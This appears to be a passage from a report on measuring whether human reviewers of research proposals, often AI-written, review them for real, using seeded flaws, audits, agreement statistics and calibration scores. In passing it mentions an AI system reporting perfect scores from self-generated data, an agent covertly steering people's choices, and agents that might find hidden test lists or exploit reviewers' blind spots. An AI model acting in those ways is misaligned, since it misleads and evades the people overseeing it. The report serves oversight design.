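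Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of flawed approvals. The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a difference between equally good reviewers at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With shares of 0.016 and 0.05, n is about 430. If two auditors each spend a day on every proposal, that is 860 working days for each reviewer, or nearly four years of work for one person.

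Stopped proposals are much more informative. About 42 percent of the proposals A stops are flawed, compared with 5 percent of those B stops, so auditing roughly 20 stops from each would usually be enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who picks at random. C has no stops to audit, but seeds would expose C quickly, because a reviewer with a 70 percent hit rate has about a 1 in 400 chance of missing all five of five seeds.

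These figures assume that the auditors never make mistakes. Suppose an auditor catches 90 percent of flawed proposals but also objects to 5 percent of sound ones. The auditor would then object to 6.4 percent of A's approvals and 9.3 percent of C's, and about three quarters of the objections to A's approvals would be wrong. Telling A from C would take about 1,400 audited approvals from each. If an approval counts as flawed only when two such auditors independently object, the number falls to about 600. This reduction is the main statistical reason for using two auditors, but it happens only if they don't make the same mistakes.

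If the organisation knows how often its auditors are wrong, it can also correct the average result:

true share flawed = (share the auditors object to − auditors' false-alarm rate) / (auditors' hit rate − auditors' false-alarm rate)

For C this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5 percent, which is correct. Kim, Yoon and colleagues used an equivalent correction for an AI model that matched criticisms from different reviews. The organisation can estimate the auditors' error rates by putting some seeds and clean controls into the audit queue. The correction removes the bias but not the noise, so it doesn't reduce the number of audits needed.

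### What an audit of approvals leaves out

An audit of approvals alone can't show the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who approved only the 100 safest proposals and stopped the other 1,900 would pass it perfectly, despite stopping 1,800 of the 1,900 sound proposals. Organisations may still be tempted to audit only approvals, because approving a bad project does visible damage and stopping a good one does not.

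The hit rate is uncertain too, because an audit of all A's approvals would find the 30 flawed ones but give no information about the 165 stops. A's hit rate could be anywhere from zero, if every stop was a mistake, to 85 percent, if every stop was correct. Kappa doesn't help, because a sample in which the reviewer approved everything always gives a kappa of 0.

### How far honest experts agree

In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees unaware of the duplication. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 percent. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1 percent, so kappa was about 0.35. Of the papers that one committee accepted,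 the other rejected 50.6 percent, so repeating the process would have changed about half of the accepted list. An earlier experiment in 2014 found disagreement on 25.9 percent of 166 papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) builds a model from reviews for another machine-learning conference. With three reviewers per committee, the model produces almost the same rate of disagreement as the 2021 experiment.

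Reviewer A's kappa against a perfect auditor is 0.50. A single reviewer whose kappa with an audit is 0.35 falls below that, but may still agree with the auditors as well as one NeurIPS committee agreed with another.

Most of the NeurIPS disagreements do not seem to have been about serious flaws. The organisers rejected only four of the disputed papers for what they considered a fatal flaw, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The organisers also showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews. In 48 percent of responses, the members described the paper as borderline, in 45 percent they stood by the original decision, and in only 7 percent they said the other committee had been right. The 7 percent figure is also a reason not to let reviewers judge for themselves whether an audit has caught them in a mistake.

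Agreement was worse on whether a paper needed an ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Raw agreement was still nearly 96 percent because both committees left almost every paper unflagged, but kappa works out at about 0.11. Such low agreement is a concern for audits of hidden hazards, which are also rare and which some experts may not think to look for.

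Evidence from research funding is closer to the review of proposals. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health and found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who reviewed the application than on what it proposed.

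But all 25 applications had won funding, so they were probably of similar quality and hard to tell apart. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) looked at 2,076 applications to the same agency, both good and bad. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the better-scoring two thirds of the applications, the standard estimate of reliability fell to zero. This is a further reason not to judge reviewers on approved proposals alone.

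The largest recent study found less agreement than that. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and estimated single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.29. The reliability of an average of k reviewers follows from that of one reviewer, r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the Research Council of Norway, where r was 0.23, two reviewers would reach 0.37. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers, depending on the funder. Specialists disagreed about 15 percent more than panel members, and in-depth reviews reduced disagreement by only about 6 percent. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement, so a few careless reviewers don't explain the disagreement.

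Two auditors would therefore answer a broad question, such as whether a proposal deserves funding, unreliably. They should do better on the narrow question of whether it has a serious flaw. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap may arise because small differences near the top of the scale can change a funding decision. Disagreement is also lower in some settings. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among experts who assessed applications for European Union research grants, and suggests that the applications' generally high quality may be part of the reason.

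AI-written proposals seem no easier to agree on. According to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, reviewers of a mix of AI-written and human-written plans for machine-learning research were consistent with one another 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Baig and colleagues found 53 percent for plans in AI safety.

Two reviewers who both stop a proposal may do so for different reasons. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared every criticism in one review of a paper with every criticism in another. When both reviewers were human, only 3.1 percent of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper. That figure understates the overlap, because even two identical reviews with nine different criticisms each would match in only 11 percent of pairs (9 of 81). By another measure, a second human reviewer raised 25.8 percent of the first one's criticisms. So if a reviewer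 stops a proposal for a missing control group and auditors stop it for a false citation, the difference doesn't discredit the reviewer.

### When disagreement counts against a reviewer

Disagreement with an audit is evidence of nominal review only when the reviewer agrees with the auditors much less than the auditors agree with each other. The organisation keeps both auditors' original answers so that it can make this comparison. Suppose the auditors' kappa with each other is 0.45. A reviewer whose kappa with each of them averages 0.40 is doing about as well as an auditor. If the average is 0.02 over several hundred decisions, the reviewer's decisions are almost unrelated to the auditors' assessments of the proposals.

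That could still have an innocent explanation. The auditors might share a view of the field that the reviewer has good reasons to reject, so the organisation should read the disputed cases before drawing a conclusion. A third expert can sort them into borderline proposals, differences about what matters, and flaws that one side missed. A reviewer who approved a trial because the benefit seemed worth a known risk has at least considered the risk. If the auditors find that the main cited paper reports the opposite of what the plan claims, and the reviewer's notes never mention it, the reviewer has missed the flaw.

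### Results as a later audit

An organisation can also carry out proposals and see how they turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with 43 plans for research on language models, 24 from an AI agent and 19 from human experts. A researcher carried out each plan without changing its core method, spending 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. Other reviewers had already scored the proposals. The scores below run from 1 to 10.

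| | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Once the ideas were carried out, the AI scores fell by between 1.05 and 1.98 points, while the human scores fell only on the overall measure, by 0.63. This left the AI ideas lower on all four measures, although with so few projects that difference could be due to chance.

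The proposal reviewers often assumed that the method would work, rarely discussed the details of the experiments, and overlooked missing comparisons and high computing costs that later reviewers noticed. A deep audit could have found some of the problems before the work began. One AI plan relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, and another chose two datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed. Six AI plans called for people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Excluding those six plans did not change the conclusions.

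Scores before and after execution were almost unrelated. The correlation for the overall score was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. This is weaker evidence against the first reviewers than it seems, because with 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true one of about 0.3. Reviewer noise also weakens any correlation. If these reviewers were about as reliable as the Norwegian ones, even a perfect correlation between the quality of the plan and the quality of the finished project would be measured as only about 0.5. The study covered only new ways of prompting language models, and its AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the gap could be quite different for late-2026 systems.

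Larger datasets show a similar limit near the funding threshold. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 National Institutes of Health grants in which a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer follow-up patents. A reanalysis found that the top 2 percent of scores accounted for this association. Scores between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, where most funding decisions fall, predicted almost nothing.

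Results are more useful for showing whether reviewers as a group overrate a certain kind of proposal than for checking a single approval. Si and colleagues could do this because they assigned ideas at random, including ones that had scored badly. An organisation could likewise randomly select a few harmless proposals that it had stopped and run them, probably with AI agents doing much of the work. Someone would still need to check the agents' code, since Luo and colleagues found one system that reported perfect scores after generating its own data.

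### Auditors who are not independent

An ethics board can pass an audit more easily if it chooses the auditors, and internal audits are common among ethics boards. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* (Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues, 2014) used data on the performance of the ethics committee at Mahidol University in Thailand, extracted by three employees of the office that serves the committee. That was reasonable for counting days and documents, which was most of their task. It would be much less reasonable to have them decide whether the committee should have approved a trial, because they would be judging people they work with every day.

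Drawing auditors at random from a large pool limits the problem. If a laboratory has some allies in the pool, the chance that at least one of them audits a given proposal is at most:

auditors per proposal × allies in the pool / size of the pool

If two auditors are drawn at random from a pool of 100 that includes five allies, the chance that at least one is an ally is about 10 percent. In a pool of ten with three allies, it is 53 percent, so a small field may need auditors from outside. Letting auditors pick their cases removes the protection of random assignment even in a large pool. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference with 10,000 reviewers, 20 of whom had secretly agreed to favour one another's papers. Under random assignment, the group got 0.24 percent of its papers accepted through this favouritism. When the conference granted 30 percent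 of the members' requests to review one another, the figure rose to 71 percent. The simulated reviewers followed simple rules, but the arithmetic would be the same for auditors who volunteer for a friend's proposals.

The audited laboratory can also lose the files on its most embarrassing decisions. The organisation should report how many sampled proposals it could not audit, and also calculate the result assuming the reviewer was wrong about all of them.

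Auditors who see the first verdict may simply adopt it. In a study by Lane and colleagues, grant reviewers moved their scores towards ones that the researchers had invented, and an auditor who knows that a respected colleague approved a plan may be influenced in the same way. Agreement can also mean little when auditors talk before they decide. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose from 0.08 among individual reviewers to 0.67 within panels that had discussed the applications, but agreement between panels after discussion was −0.05, so each panel had reached a different consensus.

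People who never meet can still reach this false consensus if they use the same AI model. Suppose the reviewer and both auditors paste every proposal into the same model and copy its verdict, and the model flags 40 of the 100 flawed proposals. Their kappa would be 1, but the other 60 flawed proposals would go ahead with both auditors' approval.

Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this. Kim, Yoon and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and found that 21.0 percent of pairs of criticisms from different models made the same point, compared with 3.1 percent for two people. Part of the gap comes from list length, since the models listed about four criticisms each and two identical lists of four would score 25 percent. Even allowing for that, the models came close to repeating one another, while the people mostly did not. Some of that overlap is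 probably good, since several models may find the same real problem, but they may also miss the same problems.

Banning AI from audits would be hard to enforce and would waste a useful tool. Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26 percent were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged most of those correct. It is more practical to have at least one auditor write down a verdict before consulting any model, and to base the audit on checks that don't depend on a model's opinion, such as whether the cited paper contains the quoted figure and whether the pilot runs. The organisation can also add seeds that common AI models miss to the audit queue. If the auditors miss nearly all of these seeds too, their agreement with the reviewer is weak evidence that either has examined the proposals.

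## Whether reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy

An audit of yes-or-no decisions treats all approvals alike, whether the reviewer was nearly certain that the proposal was sound or had serious doubts. To capture the difference, an organisation can ask reviewers, before they decide, to estimate the probability that the proposal has a serious flaw and the probability that the experiment will give the predicted result. Seeds and deep audits later show whether there was a flaw, and the finished experiment shows whether the prediction was right.

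A reviewer is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often they turn out to be right. If a well-calibrated reviewer gives each of 100 proposals a 20 percent chance of having a flaw, about 20 of them will have one. Stated probabilities can also reveal that a reviewer lacks the power to reject proposals. A reviewer who approves a proposal despite giving it a 60 percent chance of a serious flaw may feel unable to refuse.

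### The Brier score and its three parts

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. People get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, a reviewer who believes the chance of a flaw is 20 percent can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 20 percent, and about 0.18 by saying 5 percent.

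Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, explains how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the organisation groups together all the proposals that received the same probability:

- calibration error = average of (stated probability − share flawed in the group)²
- resolution = average of (share flawed in the group − base rate)²
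- uncertainty = base rate × (1 − base rate)

The averages run over all proposals, so larger groups count for more. Resolution is high when the proposals a reviewer worries about are flawed much more often than the others.

In the running example, 100 of 2,000 proposals are flawed, so the uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. A reviewer who gives every proposal a 5 percent chance of being flawed is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.0475 without reading any of them. Of the 165 proposals that reviewer A stops, 42 percent are flawed, compared with 1.6 percent of the rest. If A states those probabilities, A scores about 0.035.

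| Reviewer | Stated for the 165 stopped | Stated for the rest | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| A | 42% | 1.6% | 0 | 0.0126 | 0.0349 |
| A, if overconfident | 90% | 1.6% | 0.0187 | 0.0126 | 0.0536 |
| B, who stops proposals at random | 42% | 1.6% | 0.0126 | 0 | 0.0601 |

The overconfident version of A scores worse than someone who read nothing, despite being just as good at telling flawed proposals from sound ones. An organisation that knows A's habits can correct for the overconfidence by treating A's "90 percent" as 42 percent. No correction would help with B, whose probabilities are unrelated to the proposals. Resolution is therefore much better evidence than calibration that a reviewer read the proposals.

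However, a reviewer can get a little resolution by looking only at the sender's name. Suppose half the proposals come from an agent whose plans are flawed 9 percent of the time, and half from one whose plans are flawed 1 percent of the time. The reviewer can then reach a resolution of 0.0016 (0.04²), about an eighth of A's. Calculating resolution separately for each agent's proposals removes this advantage.

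### Reviewers of AI-written papers

Reviewers seem to be more confident when they rate AI-written research poorly than when they rate it well. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an AI system carry out research projects without human help, and volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the resulting papers. The reviewers rated each paper from 0 to 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance, and their own confidence from 1 to 5. Mean confidence was 4.30 in reviews that gave a 0 and 3.46 in reviews that gave a 6, the highest rating any paper received.

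One likely reason is that a single defect can be enough to condemn a paper. The reviewers had access to the code and logs, and 43.5 percent of the reviews that gave a 0 reported integrity problems, such as invented citations or results that nobody could verify, compared with 2.0 percent of the reviews that gave a 6.

The reviewers' caution about the better papers looks justified. Of the 95 papers with more than one review, only two got a 6 from every reviewer, and about one would have if the reviewers had given their 6s at random. So an organisation might benefit from sending its least confident approvals to a second reviewer.

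However, these were finished papers rather than proposals, and a confidence rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability. There was also no independent record of which papers were good, so the data can't show how often reviewers were right, only when they felt sure.

### How well experts forecast research results

Studies that checked experts' forecasts against results found that the experts were often wrong, and that their confidence was only sometimes a useful guide to their accuracy. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) surveyed the leaders of 740 new trials for *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*. Each leader estimated the chance that their own trial would have a positive main result, recruit enough patients and finish on time. The resolution figures below are approximate and were calculated from the published scores.

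| | Average forecast | How often it happened | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.064 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Enough patients | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.150 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Finished on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.406 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Trial leaders who forecast the main results of their own trials scored no better than someone who always says 50 percent. They had some ability to tell which trials would succeed, but their optimism cancelled out the benefit. They were also far too optimistic about finishing on time, and could barely tell which trials would do so. Reviewers may do better because they aren't forecasting their own projects, but a reviewer who accepts a proposer's timetable without question will share any optimism in it.

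Experts can be badly wrong about other people's work too. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts about attempts to repeat six cancer experiments. On average, the experts gave a 75 percent chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect. None of the five repeats with results did, and the more confident experts were less accurate on this question. The forecasts therefore had a large calibration error. Because all five outcomes were the same, the study can't measure resolution, which is whether the experts could tell a repeatable finding from an unrepeatable one.

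Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reports results from BrainBench, a test in which 171 experts chose between the real summary of a study and a version with altered results. The experts were right 63.4 percent of the time and language models 81.4 percent. Both were right more often when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, but it is closer to resolution, because accuracy can rise with confidence even when everyone is overconfident.

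The best evidence that experts know when to trust their own judgment comes from *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which used 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts answered only about 20 percent correctly. They also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar overall accuracy, but their ratings barely predicted which of their answers were correct. The experts answered questions in their own specialities, so a reviewer who covers a whole field might be worse at judging when they are right.

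Results for AI research are less encouraging. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers to compare 45 pairs of ideas about language models and say which idea in each pair had done better on benchmarks. Five people judged each pair, and the majority was right 48.9 percent of the time, which is close to chance. With so few pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 63 percent. The best expert on each topic was right 60.0 percent of the time, but this figure is inflated because the team picked the best experts using the same 45 pairs. An AI system trained on past results was right 64.4 percent of the time.

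Mathematically complex ideas that didn't work often misled the experts, which is a concern if AI systems can easily add impressive mathematics to a plan. The experts didn't give probabilities, so nobody knows whether they were more accurate when they felt sure.

No study seems to compare people with the latest models on this task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested only models, on 269 ideas that AI systems had proposed and carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting 82 percent of the time whether an idea would help or hurt. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in how much the score changed. All five models underestimated large changes.

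AI models can also have good resolution but poor calibration. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were better than chance at telling true from false claims when shown evidence, but their Brier scores were worse than those from always answering 50 percent, mainly because the models were underconfident.

### No results for rejected proposals

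An organisation normally gets results only for the proposals it approves, and this can completely hide a reviewer's skill. Reviewer A stopped 165 proposals and gave each of the 1,835 approved ones the same 1.6 percent chance of a flaw. All of A's skill lies in separating these two groups, so among the approved proposals alone, A has zero resolution and looks the same as someone who says 1.6 percent every time.

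Deep audits can find the flaws in stopped proposals, but to check forecasts of results, the organisation has to run a few of those proposals, chosen at random. If it draws 20 of A's 165 stopped proposals, each counts as 8.25 proposals in the score. Random selection is necessary because a director who picked the most promising rejects would make A look too harsh.

This may be affordable for research that runs entirely on computers. Tang and colleagues report a cost of about $1,120 per paper, including computing, so 20 such projects would cost around $22,000. Twenty clinical trials would cost far more. The organisation must also leave dangerous proposals out of the lottery, so the results will cover only the cheaper and safer proposals that A stopped.

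### Late results and failed experiments

Benjamin and colleagues surveyed trial leaders between 2013 and 2017, but by June 2019 only 104 of the 740 trials had a usable main result. Those early results may not be typical, since researchers may publish positive findings sooner. An organisation can check some forecasts sooner by also asking about the next few weeks, such as whether the pilot will run or the team will recruit its first ten patients by March. Someone who predicts such milestones well may still be poor at predicting the final result.

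A proposal can be good even if its result is disappointing. Tang and colleagues told their reviewers to count a well-motivated hypothesis as a contribution even if an experiment had rigorously disproved it. For the same reason, an organisation should score the two probabilities separately.

Scoring reviewers on results could also encourage them to approve only experiments whose results are easy to predict. If an experiment has a 95 percent chance of giving the predicted result, a perfectly calibrated reviewer will score 0.0475 on average. If the chance is 50 percent, the same reviewer will average a worse 0.25, although the organisation will probably learn more from the experiment. Comparing reviewers on the same set of proposals, chosen before anyone decides which to approve, removes most of this incentive.

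### Enough forecasts to judge one person

Most of these studies provide more evidence about groups than about individuals. Each trial leader made one forecast of each kind, and the BrainBench experts answered about six questions each. Even with 50 rounds, *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, has only marginal statistical power.

When flaws are rare, it takes more proposals to test a reviewer's confidence. An organisation would need about 630 ordinary proposals with known answers to have an 80 percent chance of telling reviewer A from someone who always puts the chance of a flaw at 5 percent. If half the proposals had planted flaws, it would need only about 30 to tell A from someone who always says 50 percent, the base rate in that test.

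However, a test like that distorts calibration. About 93 percent of the proposals A stops in the test would be flawed, so A's usual confidence of 42 percent would look far too low, although it is exactly right for ordinary work. The organisation can correct for this by giving the planted flaws less weight or by telling reviewers what share of the test proposals are flawed. In the study of scientific evidence, giving AI models the base rate improved their scores somewhat.

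Small samples also make resolution look better than it is. If a reviewer picks at random among five probabilities for each of 40 proposals, luck alone will produce a resolution of about a tenth ((5 − 1)/40) of the uncertainty. Siegert describes a correction that reduces this bias but can't remove it entirely. Asking several questions about each proposal, for instance about its budget and timetable as well as its flaws, gives more forecasts to score. These forecasts provide less information than the same number about separate proposals, because one unexpected problem can make several of them wrong.

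### Copying the AI's estimate

A reviewer can copy an AI model's probability instead of making their own forecast, and may still score well. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, found that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, predicted results at least as accurately as human forecasters. But the reviewer also copies the model's mistakes, and the models that Ho and colleagues tested rated most unsound proposals as sound.

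The software should record the reviewer's estimate before it shows the AI's, and keep that estimate even if the reviewer later revises it. The organisation can then check whether combining the reviewer's original estimate with the AI's gives a better Brier score than the AI's alone. If it doesn't, the reviewer is adding nothing to the forecast.

People can improve accuracy even when the model is better on average. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined neuroscientists' BrainBench answers with those of three versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model, weighting each answer by confidence. Adding a person improved every team of models, although the people were less accurate than the models. Without the weighting, teams with a person no longer did reliably better than teams of models alone. Yáñez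 and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink if models become far better than people.

A reviewer who has to record an estimate first can still privately ask a chatbot. If a reviewer's estimates rise and fall with a model's much more closely than other reviewers' do, that is a warning sign. In BrainBench, the same questions tended to be hard for different models, with an average correlation of 0.75, while the correlation between models and people was only 0.15. That gap is partly due to noise in the human figures, since only about five people answered each question. A close match is a reason to ask how the reviewer reached the estimates, but it doesn't prove copying, because the reviewer and the model might agree because both are right.

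## Using the measures together

A reviewer who misses most of the planted flaws may be careless, lack training, trust the AI too much or have no power to refuse. Each problem needs a different remedy, and an organisation can't identify which one it has from the hit rate alone. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection rates, reasons, review time and authority together, because a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

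The table shows the expected readings for five kinds of reviewer. These expectations follow from the definitions and evidence so far, but nobody seems to have tested them as a set.

| Reviewer | Seeds and controls | Stops and changes | Review log | Deep audit | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive and able | Stops most seeds, names the flaws, stops few controls | Changes to method, aim or scope where needed | Time rises with length; key files opened | Agrees about as well as the auditors do with each other | Higher for flawed proposals |
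| Attentive but out of depth | Stops seeds hardly more often than controls | Mostly wording and reporting | Looks like an able reviewer's | Little agreement | Unrelated to the flaws, sometimes confident |
| Inattentive | Misses most seeds, names almost no flaws | Few, or the same request every time | Very short; key files unopened | Close to chance | Nearly the same every time |
| Deferring to the AI | Stops what the AI warns about | Match the AI's advice | Varies | As good as the AI's advice | Close to the AI's |
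| Able but without power to refuse | Names the flaws but approves the seeds | Few binding changes | Looks like an able reviewer's | Comments agree, decisions don't | Approves proposals despite a high stated risk |

Reviewers who don't understand the work well enough to judge it are hard to identify from a log. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

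Comparing the log with the seeds can help show why a reviewer misses some of them. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checking financial briefs caught none of the seeded errors without looking anything up, 32 percent with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. If people are similar, a reviewer who opens few files may improve by opening more. One who opens everything and still misses most seeds probably needs training or a colleague with different expertise.

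### Able, or following a good AI

The rows for the able reviewer and the reviewer who defers to the AI are the easiest to confuse. Suppose an AI system attaches a recommendation to every proposal, catching 70 percent of flaws with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. A reviewer who always follows it will stop about 28 of 40 seeds and 2 of 40 controls, the same as reviewer A. This reviewer will also agree with audits about as well as A does, and the log may look acceptable too.

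*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. It doesn't report how often people would have chosen that option anyway, so some of the 86 percent may not be deference to the AI.

Hiding the recommendation on a random half of the seeds and controls distinguishes the two reviewers. Reviewer A should stop about 14 of the 20 seeds in each half. The deferring reviewer might stop 14 with the recommendation and one without it. Partial dependence on the recommendation is harder to detect. If a reviewer stops 14 seeds with it and 9 without it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 55 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

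### A year's programme for 2,000 proposals

Suppose reviewer A handles all 2,000 proposals in the running example and spends 30 minutes on each, for a total of 1,000 hours. The organisation adds 40 seeds and 40 clean controls, about three of each per month, and logs every review. After the decisions, auditors examine 30 high-stakes approvals, 30 other approvals and 40 stops.

A also states the probability of a serious flaw for a fifth of all proposals, including half of the test ones. If A were asked this about every test proposal, the question would be a clue that a proposal is a test. Most of the audited proposals should come from this fifth, or there will be few forecasts to score. But some should come from the rest, so that A can't tell which proposals will be audited.

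| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Making 40 seeds | 6 hours each, with expert checks | 240 |
| Making 40 controls | 3 hours each | 120 |
| Reviewing the 80 test proposals | 30 minutes each | 40 |
| Scoring A's written reasons | Two people, 15 minutes each per proposal | 40 |
| Auditing 100 proposals | Two auditors, 8 hours each | 1,600 |
| Settling the auditors' disagreements | 15 cases, 8 hours each | 120 |
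| Setting up and reading the logs | Includes asking A about odd cases | 100 |
| Stating probabilities | 416 proposals, 2 minutes each | 14 |
| Withdrawing seeds, appeals, debriefing | About 3 hours a week | 150 |
| **Total** | | **2,424** |

These figures are rough guesses, but the total is more than twice the time A spends reviewing. Audits account for about 70 percent of it. The table's figures also depend on the organisation already having 80 sound proposals, unknown to A, to turn into seeds and controls. Auditing 80 more to find them would add at least 1,280 hours.

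For this money, the organisation could quickly identify a reviewer who approves everything, because about five seeds will have arrived by mid-February, enough to tell such a reviewer from A. The organisation could also identify a reviewer who stops proposals at random, because the 40 audited stops would include about two flawed proposals, compared with 17 for A.

Smaller problems could easily go unnoticed. If A's hit rate fell from 70 to 20 percent halfway through the year, the seeds would almost certainly show it. A fall to 50 percent would produce a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. It would take about 290 seeds per reviewer to distinguish one who catches 70 percent of flaws from one who catches 80 percent.

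The audit of approvals is even weaker. Auditors would expect to find about one flawed proposal among 60 of A's approvals, and would have more than a one in three chance of finding none. They would notice a major failure, though. If an agent had learned A's blind spots and 16 percent of approvals were flawed, they would expect to find about ten among the 60.

The 40 test proposals with stated probabilities are enough to tell A from someone who always says 50 percent, but not to show whether A's probabilities are right for ordinary work, where flaws are rare. No part of the programme would detect a kind of flaw that was neither planted nor found by the auditors.

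### What happens when a measure becomes a target

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it a more familiar form in a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

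When several measures are used, pressure to change one often has a visible effect on another. Suppose a director orders A to stop a quarter of all proposals. A stops the usual 165 and picks another 335 at random to reach 500. The stop rate triples, but the hit rate rises only from 70 to about 75 percent, while the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 22 percent. In the programme above, A would stop about nine of the 40 controls instead of two.

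If the director instead demands at least 45 minutes per proposal, A can leave files open for longer, which raises the logged review times but leaves the hit rate at 70 percent. If pay depends on calibration, A can state the 5 percent base rate every time, and resolution falls to zero. A bonus for every seed caught would encourage A to become stricter and so raise more false alarms on the controls.

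However, a reviewer could improve their score on every measure at once by pasting each proposal into a strong AI model, leaving the file open for half an hour, and copying the model's verdict, reasons and probability. Only seeded flaws that such models miss would be likely to expose this.

### Who holds the seeds and picks the auditors

The person who holds the seeds should not report to the head of the laboratory under test, who would benefit from a good score. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI systems that write and test software, recommends keeping test sets secret and rotating them, because anyone who learns the set can prepare for it. An AI agent with broad access to the organisation's files might also find the list of seeds, so the list should be kept on a system that no agent can read. The software that launches experiments can query that system to check whether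 a particular approved proposal may run, without seeing the rest of the list.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, US rules require clinical laboratories to process test samples, whose known results are withheld from them, alongside real patient samples, or face sanctions. Research organisations could set up a shared body to test their reviewers in a similar way, or two AI laboratories could write seeds for each other if they can protect confidential plans.

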